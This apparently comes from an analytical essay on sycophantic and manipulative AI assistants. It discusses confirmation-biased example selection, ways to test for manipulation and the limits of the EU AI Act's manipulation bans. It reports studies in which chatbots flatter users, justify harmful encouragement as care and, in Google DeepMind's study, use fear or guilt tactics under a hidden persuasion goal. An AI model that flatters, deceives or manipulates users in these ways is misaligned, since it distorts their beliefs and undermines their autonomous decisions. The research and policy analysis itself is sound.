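Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this by asking 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. When a chatbot gave further examples from a random list, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent when it chose examples that fitted both the rule and the person's guess. People did no better with an ordinary chatbot, at 5.9 per cent. Both the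 ordinary chatbot and the one that matched its examples to people's guesses made them more confident.

A logical person would make the same mistake if she thought the examples were random. Suppose ten times as many sets fit the true rule as fit her guess, and she considers the two rules equally likely. Any set that fits her guess is then ten times as likely to come up if her guess is right. One such example raises her confidence from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent. But if the chatbot picks examples because they fit her guess, they give her no evidence about whether it is right.

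A stricter test is whether the assistant's choices make the user's beliefs more accurate. The drone-alert planner also chooses which true facts to mention, but it favours those that correct the operator's beliefs. If this test were used alone, however, an assistant could pass it by saying it was 99 per cent sure so that the user would end up with an accurate belief of 90 per cent. Designers therefore need to check both what the assistant says and what the user comes to believe.

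Openness is another possible test. Manipulation usually depends on concealment, so an assistant could tell people how it adapts to them and why. Explaining every choice would use up the attention it is supposed to save, but it can explain its general policy once.

An influence may still sway people who know about it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its agreement influenced them about as much as when they thought a person had. This is a limited test of openness because nobody told them the reply was designed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation suggests that a warning about the bias itself might work better.

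A designer could instead ask whether the influence serves the user's interests. But someone has to decide what those interests are, and an assistant trained on approval is a poor judge. When Williams and colleagues had their models reason in writing before answering, the models almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but it shows how easily concern for the user can serve as an excuse. Even a real benefit may not make the influence acceptable. In the survey of 147 people about deception between rescuers, many objected to it although they were told it helped the team.

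The remaining test is whether the user would endorse the influence if she understood it. This test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of manipulation because it leaves the decision to the person affected. Under it, a drone operator can accept shorter alerts and a student can ask for harsh criticism.

However, an AI's influence can itself lead users to endorse that influence. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the agreeable chatbot even after trying the alternatives, mainly because they felt it understood them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that found rare cases in which the AI undermined people's ability to make decisions. Those people initially rated the conversations positively.

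These findings show that a thumbs-up is a poor substitute for informed endorsement. They don't refute the endorsement test, because the participants who chose the agreeable chatbot didn't know how it might affect their relationships. A better approach is to ask people before a disagreement how they want the assistant to treat them, and to ask again once they can see what its advice led to. If a user decides in advance that she wants to know when she seems to be in the wrong, her annoyance at being told so shouldn't count against the assistant in training.

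### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI. It covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made (DLA Piper, 2025). It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the ban applies only when all the conditions hold.

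The EU's ban on manipulative AI could cover a chatbot that deceives a user into seriously harming herself. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that has learned to flatter. The developer could argue that the chatbot wasn't designed to manipulate users, although the ban also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The European Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

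A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or their social or economic situation, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. It also applies only if significant harm is likely. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which wouldn't necessarily put them in any of these groups.

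The underlying goal of these bans is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But a system can undermine that ability without breaking the law if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that developers should test for manipulative methods as well as harmful results.

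Experiments at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds, while others read cards that favoured one side. In conversations about public policy, 8.8 per cent of the model's messages used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When the researchers told it to use such tactics, the share rose to 30.3 per cent. Both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but neither was significantly more influential than the other. A regulator that looked only at how much people were influenced would have had little reason to treat the two versions differently.

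The requirement of significant harm also leaves out small effects on many people. A chatbot that makes someone slightly less willing to apologise probably doesn't harm her enough to break the law. When OpenAI withdrew its update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.
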